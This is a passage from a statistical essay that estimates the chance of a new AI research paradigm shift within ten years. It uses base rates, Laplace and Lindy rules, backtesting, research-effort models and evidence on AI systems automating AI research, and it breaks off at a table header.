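Suppose a forecaster borrows Sempere's 1% a year and treats it as a prior worth one shift in 100 years. Mathematically, this is a Gamma distribution proportional to exp(−100λ). As with a virtual success, the forecaster can combine it with the working list by simple addition:

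1. The prior contributes one shift and 100 years, and the working list contributes four shifts and 70 years.
2. Together they make five shifts in 170 years, an average rate of 2.9% a year.
3. The chance of no shift in the next ten years is (170/180)^5, or 75%.
4. The chance of at least one is therefore 25%.

Without the borrowed evidence, the 1/λ prior gave 41%. The borrowed evidence lowers the estimate considerably because it supplies 100 of the 170 years but only one of the five shifts. It also makes the forecaster more confident. The 90% interval for the ten-year chance now runs from 11% to 42%, which excludes the plain formula's 44%.

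A forecaster who doubts that the other technologies are relevant can keep the same average rate but give the prior less weight. For example, a prior equivalent to a quarter of a shift in 25 years also averages 1% a year, but it affects the estimate much less when combined with the record.

| Borrowed prior | Combined record | Chance of a shift in ten years | Chance the prior gave to four or more shifts in 70 years |
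|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 shifts in 70 years | 41% | Not defined |
| 0.25 shifts in 25 years | 4.25 in 95 | 35% | 6% |
| 1 shift in 100 years | 5 in 170 | 25% | 3% |
| 4 shifts in 400 years | 8 in 470 | 16% | 1% |
| 1 shift in 1,000 years | 5 in 1,070 | 5% | 0.002% |

*Calculations from the working list and a Gamma prior.*

The last column is a rough check on each prior. Under AI Impacts' average rate, treated as one shift in 1,000 years, the working list would have had a 1 in 55,000 chance of occurring. Large and robust jumps are clearly much rarer than the paradigm shifts on that list. The hundred-year prior fits the list better, but someone who relied on it in 1956 would still have been surprised by the shifts that followed.

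### Does AI belong with these technologies?

The calculation assumes that shifts in AI research resemble big jumps in fields such as aviation and radio. But any event belongs to many reference classes, which often have different rates. The transformer, for example, was an advance in software, a product of a large company's research and a new method in a young academic field. The data don't determine which of these descriptions a forecaster should use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

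Choosing a reference class may therefore restate a disagreement without settling it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technologies. Someone who already expects AI to change the world as printing did will find printing a natural comparison, while a sceptic will prefer a technology that changed less.

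A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* attacks Davidson's starting point more directly, saying that nobody can identify a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability, and that the idea is useless. Davidson can partly avoid this criticism by expressing the same judgement over a longer period. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which people can compare with how long other ambitious projects took.

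One defence of broad reference classes is that forecasters sometimes have nothing better. A comment on the forum post *The technology bucket error* argues that nobody can yet know which narrow class AGI belongs to, because there is no AGI to test. It compares forecasters to a patient who will certainly die without a bone marrow transplant, which has a 66% death rate. The patient can't know whether they will survive the transplant, so they have to decide from the overall rate. This defence is reasonable for AGI but weaker for paradigm shifts, because four earlier shifts are available to examine.

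A forecaster who ignores other technologies still has to judge which cases are similar enough to count together. Putting expert systems and transformers on the same list already makes that judgment. The forecaster can decide how much weight to give each reference class partly by checking how well it would have predicted AI's own history, as in the table above.

An academic who reviewed Davidson's report would keep several priors, each with its own weight, instead of averaging them into one. A single probability of 50% doesn't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown. The difference can matter when deciding whether to prepare for a shift, because a cautious person may want to plan around the prior under which being unprepared would do the most harm. Davidson agreed that averaging suits people who maximise expected benefit but doesn't suit everyone.

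Changes of method in other research fields, such as the successive techniques for sequencing DNA, would be a closer reference class than jumps in performance. A forecaster could count them by the same standard as the shifts in AI and give them considerable weight. AI Impacts and Sempere counted jumps in performance, so their results deserve much less weight. A prior equivalent to observing a quarter of a shift in 25 years seems about right for those results, and it lowers the estimated chance of a shift within ten years by six percentage points.

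## Updating the estimate as years pass

A forecaster can easily keep a base rate current. With one virtual success added to the record, the average rate after S shifts in T years is (S+1)/T. Each year adds one to T and each shift adds one to S, so the estimate falls slowly in years without a shift and rises immediately when one occurs.

Someone who had kept the working list since 1956, and added each shift in the year it happened, would have made these estimates:

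| End of | Shifts so far (S) | Years (T) | Estimated rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 0 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 1979 | 0 | 23 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 1 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 1989 | 1 | 33 | 6.1% |
| 1990 | 2 | 34 | 8.8% |
| 2011 | 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 2012 | 3 | 56 | 7.1% |
| 2016 | 3 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 2017 | 4 | 61 | 8.2% |
| 2026 | 4 | 70 | 7.1% |

*Calculations from the working list, with one virtual success.*

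Expert systems nearly doubled the estimate because they were the first shift on the list. The transformer raised it by less than a quarter, since by then there were three earlier shifts and 60 years of history. The estimate has stayed between 5.5% and 8.8% since 1980.

The figures before 1980 depend entirely on the virtual success. At the end of 1957, after one year without a shift, the formula would have given a rate of one shift a year. Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives examples of the same fault. After a second country got the bomb, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950 at 50%. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The fault matters less for paradigm shifts now than it did in 1966, because the count now includes four real shifts as well as the virtual one.

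### How far a quiet year should move a forecast

If 2027 passes without a shift, the annual estimate will fall from 7.1% to 7.0%. If there is a shift, it will rise to 8.5%, and 13 more years without another would bring it back to 7.1%.

The large rise and the small fall balance because quiet years are much more common. Weighted by their probabilities, next year's possible estimates average to this year's estimate. A forecaster who expected a lower average would already have a reason to lower the estimate today.

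| End of | New shifts after 2026 | Estimated rate a year | Chance of a shift in the following ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 7.1% | 49% |
| 2031 | None | 6.7% | 47% |
| 2036 | None | 6.3% | 45% |
| 2036 | One | 7.5% | 51% |
| 2036 | Two | 8.8% | 56% |
| 2056 | None | 5.0% | 38% |

*Calculations from the working list, with one virtual success.*

After thirty more years without a shift, the chance of one in the following ten would still be 38%. Many people would lower their estimate much further, and they could be right if they think the present paradigm may be the last. Suppose a forecaster gives that possibility 10% now, as in the earlier example. Thirty years without a shift would raise it to about 40%, because a gap that long is certain if no more shifts are coming but has only a 17% chance under the working list. The forecaster's ten-year chance of a shift would fall from 44%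 today to 23% in 2056.

A year can also seem quiet because nobody has recognised its shift yet. At the end of 2022, a forecaster who had not counted the transformer would have estimated 6.1% a year, while the full list gives 7.6%. Adding the transformer later corrects the error completely, because the formula uses only the number of shifts and the length of the window.

### Scoring the method on its own past

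After S shifts in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − (1+10/T)^−(S+1). A forecaster can test this method by applying it at earlier dates, using only the shifts that had happened by then.

| Forecast made at the end of | Chance of a shift in ten years | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50% | No shift | 0.25 |
| 1976 | 33% | Expert systems | 0.44 |
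| 1986 | 44% | Statistical learning | 0.32 |
| 1996 | 49% | No shift | 0.24 |
| 2006 | 42% | Deep learning | 0.33 |
| 2016 | 46% | Transformers | 0.29 |

*Calculations from the working list.*

The last column compares each forecast with the outcome, which is 1 if there was a shift and 0 if there was not. The 1976 forecast of 33%, for example, has an error of 0.67, or 0.44 when squared. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, and lower scores are better. Here it is about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

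This is weak evidence against the method. The six forecasts add up to an expected 2.6 decades with a shift, and there were four. Even if every forecast had been exactly right, four or more decades would have contained a shift about 24% of the time. The method also had little room to score well, because correct forecasts so close to 50% would score about 0.24 on average. Forecasting 67% every time would have scored 0.22, but nobody could have known in 1966 to choose that number.

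The result also depends on which paradigm changes are listed. Adding the symbolic turn of about 1970, which historians dispute, improves the score from 0.31 to 0.24. With that one addition, the method goes from doing worse than a constant forecast of 50% to doing better.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Whoever writes the list in 2026 knows which methods lasted, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. By Hao's dating, the move to statistical learning was still under way in 1996. Someone who left it off the list that year would have forecast 36% instead of 49%. The six forecasts also reuse the same few shifts, so they aren't six independent tests. A convincing score would need forecasts written down in advance, with a stated rule for deciding whether a shift had happened.

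### Forecasting from the last shift alone

Lindy's Law needs only the time since the last event, which is even less information than the count requires. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same rule in 1993 by assuming that people observe things at random moments. In the derivation below, T is the number of years since the last shift, not the length of the whole record.

1. The full gap between the last shift and the next one is N years. N is unknown, but T of those years have passed.
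2. If the present is not a special moment within the gap, the fraction T/N is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. The next shift comes within t years if N is no more than T+t. This is the same as T/N being at least T/(T+t).
4. The chance of that is 1 − T/(T+t), which equals t/(T+t).

The chance is 50% when t equals T, which is Lindy's Law, and 25% when t is a third of T. Alexander's 25% figures come from the second case. A third of the nine years since the transformer is three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, and a third of the sixteen years since then is 5.3 years, which he rounds to five.

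This rule also leaves a substantial chance of a very long wait. After nine years, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than another 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than another 81. "Nine more years" is the median wait, since the mean is infinite. Alexander considers Lindy's Law an upper bound, because he expects the growing number of researchers to bring the next advance sooner.

Gott's argument is closely related to a Poisson count. A record of T years with no shifts and one virtual success gives a chance of (1+t/T)^−1 that the next t years will be quiet, which is Gott's formula. Using Lindy's Law therefore amounts to starting the record at the last shift and ignoring everything before it.

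Davidson thinks a rule like Lindy's Law may be acceptable when the main reason to expect something to last is that it has lasted so far, and gives Christianity as an example. The history of AI offers more evidence than the time since the last shift, but Lindy's Law ignores it. If two fields both had their last shift nine years ago, the rule gives them the same forecast, even if one has had four shifts in 70 years and the other only one.

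This method also reacts too strongly to a recent shift. At the end of 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 91% chance of another shift within ten years, compared with 53% from the full count. The two methods now give 53% and 49%, but they are this close only because the current wait of nine years happens to be moderate.

Sevilla and Erdil show how earlier gaps can change a forecast of large earthquakes in Chile. They estimate a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years using only the date of the last one, 62% using the last three, and 56% using the last fourteen. The estimate rises with three dates because the two gaps between them were short, and it falls with fourteen because those gaps were unusually short compared with the rest of the record.

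Lindy's Law does slightly better than the count on the six past decades, though the difference is too small to mean much. If we count years from 1956 for forecasts made before the first shift, its forecasts would have been 50%, 33%, 63%, 63%, 38% and 71%. Their Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

A fairer test would use many similar events and forecasts made in advance. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up such a test with 206 mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia that were still open in November 2022. Laplace's rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n+2) chance of being solved in the next year, so the chance falls with each year it stays open. Using the rule this way is almost the same as applying Lindy's Law to each conjecture separately.

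From these chances, Sempere simulated how many of the conjectures mathematicians would solve:

| Period | Sempere's 90% interval | Sempere's 98% interval | Expected number at a constant 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 12 |

*The last column is a calculation from the half-life described below.*

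If the number fell outside the 99% interval, Sempere would become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule for arbitrary subjects. He would then see whether another version of the rule, such as one with extra virtual events, worked better. The first check was due around the end of 2025, but he does not appear to have published a result.

Older data give some reason to expect Laplace's rule to fail. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used AI Impacts' list of notable conjectures, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The share still open fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, so the chance of a solution stays at about 0.6% a year however long a conjecture has been open. Laplace's rule instead gives a conjecture an 8% chance of being solved in the next year if it has been open for ten years, and a 0.5% chance if it has been open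 for 200.

If the constant rate applied to Sempere's list, the expected number of solutions would be just below his 98% interval after three years and far below it after ten. The three-year check could still mislead, because the list would have about a 16% chance of reaching at least six solutions by luck. The chance of reaching 23 after ten years would be well under 1%.

Bergal warns that the half-life may be wrong because it comes from conjectures that people remember. Old conjectures may be easier to remember if someone solved them, while very hard ones may become famous because nobody has solved them. Sempere also left conjectures with too little Wikipedia coverage off his list. And one new technique could solve several conjectures at once, so the list contains less independent evidence than its length suggests.

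Sempere describes a quicker test that uses a 2015 copy of the Wikipedia list. Someone would choose the number of virtual events that best fits the solutions found by 2018, then check whether it predicts how many were found by 2022. He did not run the test because checking every conjecture would take too long.

A poor result would be stronger evidence against Lindy's Law than against the estimate from the working list. None of the conjectures in the test has an earlier success, so the forecast depends heavily on the virtual success. The working list has four shifts on record, so adding the virtual success raises its ten-year chance only from 41% to 49%.

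### A forecast from the two latest shifts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is one of the few forecasters who said in advance how years without a paradigm shift would change his view. In 2022 he thought that human-level AI was about one transformer-sized shift away. Earlier waves of enthusiasm for new machine learning methods had come ten to fifteen years apart, but the transformer came only about five years after deep learning took off. By 2022 another five years had passed, so the gap between the two latest shifts suggested that the next one was due.

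Wentworth didn't think the next paradigm shift had arrived. He had considered diffusion models but decided they did not open up new kinds of application the way transformers had. He also suspected that the five-year gap was unusually short and that the next shift would be harder. He therefore gave a 20% to 30% chance of AGI in about five years. If another year or two passed without a shift, he would move "quite a bit" towards expecting a much longer wait.

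His later yearly posts don't clearly show that change. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gave no new forecast and called timelines mostly irrelevant to his plans unless they fall to about 18 to 24 months. At the end of 2024, he wrote that if reasoning models could improve themselves in general ways, AI might reach that point in two or three years. He thought it more likely that they could not. In that case, he thought AGI was still about one transformer-sized shift away and roughly ten years seemed reasonable. He also thought an AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, would then be likely within about a year, but none came in 2025.

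Ten years is at the short end of the 10 to 15 years Wentworth expected in 2021, even though two more years had passed without what he considered a shift. He may have lengthened his estimate and then shortened it again because of other evidence, but he doesn't say so in the posts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no timeline, although a reader asked in the comments how his timeline had changed.

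With the working list, two years without a shift after 2022 would have lowered the estimated rate only from 7.6% to 7.4%. A forecaster who relied on fewer shifts would have updated faster, but still slowly. Suppose that in 2017 someone thought it equally likely that shifts came every five years on average or every fifteen. After five years without a shift, the probability of the faster rate would have fallen from 50% to 34%. It would have been 28% after seven years and 23% after nine.

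The weight falls slowly because, in a Poisson process, long gaps are common even when the rate is high. With an average gap of five years, about a quarter of gaps last longer than seven. A delay of one or two years would be stronger evidence if shifts came at regular intervals, but the gaps on the working list (10, 22 and 5 years) are too irregular to support that assumption.

### Letting old shifts count less

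Wentworth relied on the latest shifts, while a plain count gives every shift the same weight. Under that count, four shifts in the 1950s followed by decades without one would give the same estimate as four in the 2020s. If the rate may have changed, a forecaster will want to give recent decades more weight without ignoring earlier ones.

A discount factor does this gradually. With a half-life of 20 years, a shift from 20 years ago counts half as much as one today, and a shift from 40 years ago counts a quarter as much. On the working list, expert systems count as 0.20 of a shift, statistical learning as 0.29, deep learning as 0.62 and the transformer as 0.73, for a total of 1.84. The forecaster must discount the years in the same way, or the rate would fall simply because the shifts were getting older. The 70 years then count as 26.3, and the rate is 1.84/26.3, or 7.0% a year. The undiscounted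 rate, also without a virtual success, is 5.7%.

| Half-life | Discounted record | Rate a year, without a virtual success | Ten-year chance without a virtual success | Ten-year chance with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 4 shifts in 70 years | 5.7% | 41% | 49% |
| 40 years | 2.6 in 41 | 6.5% | 44% | 55% |
| 20 years | 1.8 in 26 | 7.0% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1.0 in 14 | 7.3% | 42% | 66% |

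*Calculations from the working list.*

Discounting makes the estimate respond faster to new events. A quiet year reduces the undiscounted rate by about 1.4% of its value, and the rate with a 20-year half-life by 3.7%. But discounting also gives older evidence less weight, so the choice of prior matters more. The prior's virtual success adds 8 percentage points to the estimated chance of a paradigm change within ten years when the forecaster uses the full record, and 24 points with a ten-year half-life. Six past decades are too few to choose a half-life by how well it would have forecast them.

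Change-point detection assumes that the rate changed abruptly from one constant value to another, and finds the date of change that makes the record most likely. For a period with S shifts in T years, the best-fitting rate is S/T, and the likelihood of the record at that rate is proportional to (S/T)^S × exp(−S). The likelihood for a particular date is the product of the likelihoods for the periods before and after it.

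On the working list, the date that best fits a change in rate is just before expert systems in 1980. The list has no shifts in the 24 years before then and four in the 46 years since. Allowing the rate to change there makes the record (70/46)^4, or 5.4, times as likely as it is under one constant rate. A change just before deep learning, with two shifts in the first 56 years and two in the last 14, makes the record only 2.4 times as likely.

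A factor of 5.4 is only weak evidence that the rate changed. A model with two rates always fits at least as well as a model with one, because the forecaster can adjust an extra rate and the date of the change. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common correction for this, the factor would have to be at least 7.4 to favor two rates. Chance could also easily produce a similar pattern. If four shifts fell at random within 70 years, there would be a 36% chance of at least 24 years without one at the beginning or the end.

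Change-point detection works much better with many events. The rise in earthquakes in the central and eastern United States described earlier was obvious without a subtle test. A forecaster with only four shifts can instead give some weight to both possibilities, that the rate has changed and that it hasn't. The full record gives a 49% chance of a shift in the next ten years, and a window that opens with expert systems in 1980 gives 54%. Weighting the two equally gives about 52%.

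## Whether the rate stays constant

The forecasts so far give 1960 and 2025 the same chance of a new paradigm, although far more people worked on AI in 2025. A forecaster who thinks that research effort produces the shifts can measure the rate per unit of effort instead of per year, just as a driver's accidents can be counted per mile instead of per year. Statisticians call the denominator of such a rate the exposure.

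### Counting effort instead of years

The Poisson model still works when the rate changes over time:

1. Let λ(u) be the rate at time u. As with a constant rate, the chance of no shift in the coming period is exp(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of shifts. Here Λ is the integral of λ(u) over the period.
2. Suppose the rate is proportional to research effort, so that λ(u) = c × E(u). Here E(u) is the effort per year and c is the unknown number of shifts per unit of effort. Λ is then c times the total effort in the period.
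3. The record contains S shifts and a total past effort of X. Effort now has the role that time had before, so the posterior for c has the same form as the earlier posterior for λ, with X in place of T.
4. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one shift during a future effort of x is 1 − (1+x/X)^−(S+1).

If effort has grown by 7% a year since 1956, it is now 114 times its starting level, and the 70-year total is about 1,670 times a year's effort at the 1956 level. The next ten years would add about 1,630 more, nearly as much as the whole past, because effort doubles about every ten years and each doubling period contains roughly as much effort as all the years before it. The ratio of future to past effort, x/X, is therefore 0.98. This makes the chance of a shift within ten years 1 − 1.98^−5, or 97%, compared with 49% when counting years.

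The 97% estimate is based on the assumption that an hour of research is as likely to produce a shift today as it was in 1956. If shifts get harder to find, the rate becomes c × E(u)/D(u), where D(u) is the difficulty of finding one. If D(u) grows by 7% a year, as E(u) does, the rate is constant again and the chance returns to 49%.

Between these cases, extra effort increases the rate, but with diminishing returns. One simple model makes the rate proportional to effort raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, four times the effort doubles the rate.

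| Power of effort | Growth in the rate each year | Ten-year chance | Fit to the four dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (difficulty cancels effort) | 0% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 84% | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 5.2% | 93% | 0.9 |
| 1 (no increase in difficulty) | 7% | 97% | 0.4 |

*Calculations from the working list, with effort growing by 7% a year and one virtual success. The last column compares the likelihood of the four dates with their likelihood under a constant rate.*

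The dates on the working list are weak evidence for choosing among these models. A slowly rising rate fits the dates best, but only about 1.4 times as well as a constant rate. Yet the models' forecasts range from 49% to 97%, a wider range than the choice of prior produced. A forecaster therefore needs evidence from outside the list about how fast effort has grown and how much harder the work has become.

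### How fast has effort grown?

Nobody has counted AI researchers every year since 1956, so forecasters usually count papers. This seems reasonable for computer science as a whole. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in papers from 2010 to 2025 to growth in the number of authors. But most of the newcomers had published before, so the growth may partly reflect experienced researchers moving to new outlets.

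The assumption of 7% annual growth fits the longer record fairly well. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Over that period the number of conference papers rose 8-fold and journal papers 18-fold, or about 7% and 10% a year. Applying the 7% rate to years before 1990 is a guess.

Growth has been much faster recently. The number of papers at five leading conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). That is about 26% a year, though this slightly exaggerates the growth because one of the five did not meet in 2014. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions to arXiv had grown by about 9% a year for three decades before growth sped up in mid-2022, and that AI research accounted for the change. An AI model carried out most of that analysis under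 his direction.

These figures make strict proportionality hard to believe. If effort grew by 7% a year until 2014 and 26% a year afterwards, about 82% of all AI research since 1956 has been done since 2014. Only one of the four shifts on the working list, the transformer, came in that period. If shifts arrived in proportion to papers, the chance of so few since 2014 would be about 2%. Adding reasoning models to the list raises this to about 5%. Under the same assumption, the chance of a shift in the next ten years would be above 99.9% if the growth continued.

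Computation is an even worse direct measure of exposure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, three-quarters of all the training computation in history would fall within the past twelve months, and the next decade would contain about a million times as much as the entire past. Using computation as the measure would therefore imply about a million times as many paradigm shifts, which is implausible.

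A forecaster can count doublings of computation instead, much as Davidson treated each 1% increase as a trial. The forecaster might assume that computation doubled every two years from 1956 to 2010, as the density of computer chips did for much of that time, and has doubled twice a year since. That makes 59 doublings so far and 20 more in the next ten years, which gives a 77% chance of a shift in those ten years. If computation had grown at a steady pace throughout, counting doublings would be the same as counting years.

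### Do shifts get harder to find?

The best-known evidence on whether research gets harder comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could improve a technology by the same percentage every year.

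The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chip research fell by 6.8% a year. If it fell as fast in AI, 7% annual growth in effort would almost exactly offset the decline, and the rate of paradigm shifts would stay constant. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at similar rates for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the firms they examined.

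These are all cases of improvement within an established line of work, whereas a paradigm shift opens a new one. Each line may eventually stop yielding improvements, as steam power did, while new lines such as electricity and semiconductors keep overall progress going. Bloom and colleagues consider this possibility by examining the whole American economy, which includes new lines. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Because effort rose by less than productivity fell, growth slowed by a little under half.

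This is the closest of their results to the question about AI, but it measures economic growth, not the number of new lines, and a young field may have more easy discoveries left than a whole economy does. Bloom and his co-authors also define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

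AI research itself provides some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at the leading laboratories, counting both staff and computation for experiments, has roughly tripled each year. The training computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen fairly steadily, by about two-thirds a year. If tripling effort every year only keeps progress at the same percentage rate, ideas are getting harder to find in AI too. But these figures are rough and cover only a few years within one paradigm.

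The number of papers may also be a poor measure of the effort that leads to new paradigms. *Could AI slow science?* reports that the number of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. Another version of the same essay, *How AI could slow scientific progress*, gives the example of geologists who tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. No number of papers on cooling would have led them to plate tectonics. If most of the growth in AI papers since 2014 is work on existing methods, the effort that could produce a paradigm shift has grown more slowly than the number of papers.

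### Alexander's claim that the two cancel

Alexander argues that advances usually get harder to find, but fields also gain researchers, so the time between advances stays about constant. In Astral Codex Ten, he adds that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any scientific field before, and that AI systems will soon add to that number. He therefore treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait for the next advance.

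The evidence from economics supports the first part of his argument, but it doesn't show why the cancellation should be exact. A commenter in *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs* raised this objection, pointing out that Alexander's examples show only that inputs grow faster than results. The commenter also offered a simple model in which the cancellation does occur. Someone throws darts blindly at a wall with a line on it and records only the closest throw so far.

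As an added illustration, the dart model gives a forecast if each paradigm shift is a new record. After X throws, the chance that the next x throws include a new record is x/(X+x), because every throw is equally likely to be the best. If effort grows by 7% a year, the next ten years hold 0.98 times as many throws as the whole past, so the chance of a new record is 0.98/1.98, or 49%. This matches the forecast from counting years only by coincidence. But under the model, a rate can stay constant while effort grows exponentially, because each doubling of the total number of throws brings the same expected number of records.

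In this model, the rate of records depends on how fast effort grows, not on its size. That favours the second part of Alexander's argument. If effort has grown by 26% a year since 2014 and keeps growing at that rate, the chance of a record within ten years rises to 89%. A forecaster using the model would have expected 1.7 shifts between 2014 and 2026. The working list has one, or two if reasoning models are counted, which neither confirms the model nor gives much evidence against it.

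Difficulty could also rise faster when effort does, because a field that expands faster may use up its easy discoveries sooner. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so quickly because effort there grew so sharply.

Alexander is probably right that a constant rate is a better starting point than one proportional to effort. His expectation that shifts will come faster is reasonable but less certain. Giving 60% weight to a constant rate, 30% to a rate proportional to the square root of effort and 10% to one proportional to effort yields a 64% chance of a shift within ten years. These weights are a judgement, and the four dates are too few to correct them.

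### AI that does AI research

The strongest reason to expect the rate to rise is that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are running on the company's main internal platform at any time.

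The figures depend partly on Claude's own judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes.

Automating part of a process speeds up the whole by less than one might expect, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before. Research would then take 74% as long and go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for the next 64%, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, and the remaining 10% of the work would take almost a quarter of the new total time. Anthropic has already met this problem, as its staff now have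 trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A faster pace of research would raise the forecast only if it also produced shifts faster. If the rate of shifts rose today to 1.35 times its historical average and stayed there, the next ten years would be equivalent to 13.5 years at the average rate, and the chance of a shift in that time would be 59%. At twice the average rate, the chance would be 72%.

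So far, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Surveys give larger numbers for individual workers. In one cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In another, Anthropic's staff put the gain at about four times, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high.

Cunningham and his co-authors also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computation. Three quantities determine the answer:

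- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured well;
- the extra points from each rise in efficiency by a factor of e, which they put at 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three exceeds 1. The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Over those 16 points, the fourfold gain, even if real, would be only 9% per point, and a twofold gain would be about 4%. The authors conclude that AI progress probably does not currently sustain its own acceleration,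 though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

The rate of research can change even below this threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from progress that amplifies itself, and in its model either can occur without looking like the other. With AI's help, a laboratory could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. A single doubling would matter a great deal for a ten-year forecast.

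It is less clear whether AI helps with paradigm shifts in particular. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the largest gains where a computer can easily check a result, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Agents might therefore speed up ordinary improvements while major breakthroughs still depend on people. But they also describe a scenario in which a system built to improve benchmark scores gets around this limit by discovering a much more efficient way of learning.

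Publication records show no sign yet that agents have sped up AI research. Contaldi found a second jump in submissions between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods, but it appeared in fields such as mathematics and not in the AI categories. The lack of a jump in those categories is only weak evidence about the leading laboratories, which keep much of their work private. Paper counts may also be misleading as a measure of exposure, because papers written with agents could raise them without any increase in human effort.

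### What could make shifts rarer

Alexander argues that laboratories won't risk pursuing alternatives as long as larger LLMs keep giving better results. If he is right, the growth in their staff and computers would add little to the search for a new paradigm. This reluctance seems the most important of the forces that could lower the rate, because the leading laboratories control so much of the field's computing power. It might be temporary, since Alexander expects them to try other approaches quickly if scaling stops working.

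Experiments also require a lot of computation. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computation for research and development went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. Thousands of additional agents with ideas would help little if they had to wait for computers to test those ideas. A new architecture may need especially large tests. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so a researcher who could run only small experiments could have underestimated it, and might also underestimate the transformer's successor.

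Growth in computing power could slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several heads of AI companies have also called for slower development, though they disagree about how to do it. A coordinated slowdown would directly reduce exposure, but President Trump has rejected new rules.

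Secrecy wastes effort because laboratories may repeat failed experiments that others have kept to themselves. Cunningham and his co-authors found little public information on the training computation of models since 2024 and none on how much the laboratories spend running AI for their own research. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across several organisations even when it isn't within any one of them. Less sharing would weaken this effect. Most work in the field also can't build on an unpublished method, so secrecy could delay a shift or keep it off the list for years after the method is discovered.

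If these obstacles halved the historical rate, the next ten years would be equivalent to five years at that rate, and the chance of a shift would fall to 29%. Halving the rate lowers the constant-rate forecast by about as much as doubling it raises the forecast, within a few percentage points. The case for a higher rate seems somewhat stronger, because the growth in effort has already happened, while the obstacles mostly limit how much of that growth goes into the search for new paradigms.

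### Where the window should start

A simpler way to allow for a changing rate is to ignore the distant past. Someone who thinks that modern AI research began with deep learning might open the window in 2012. Sevilla and Erdil's rule excludes the event that opens a window, which leaves one shift, the transformer, in 14 years. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one shift in the next ten years is 1 − (24/14)^−2, or 66%.

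| Window opens with | Shifts counted | Years | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
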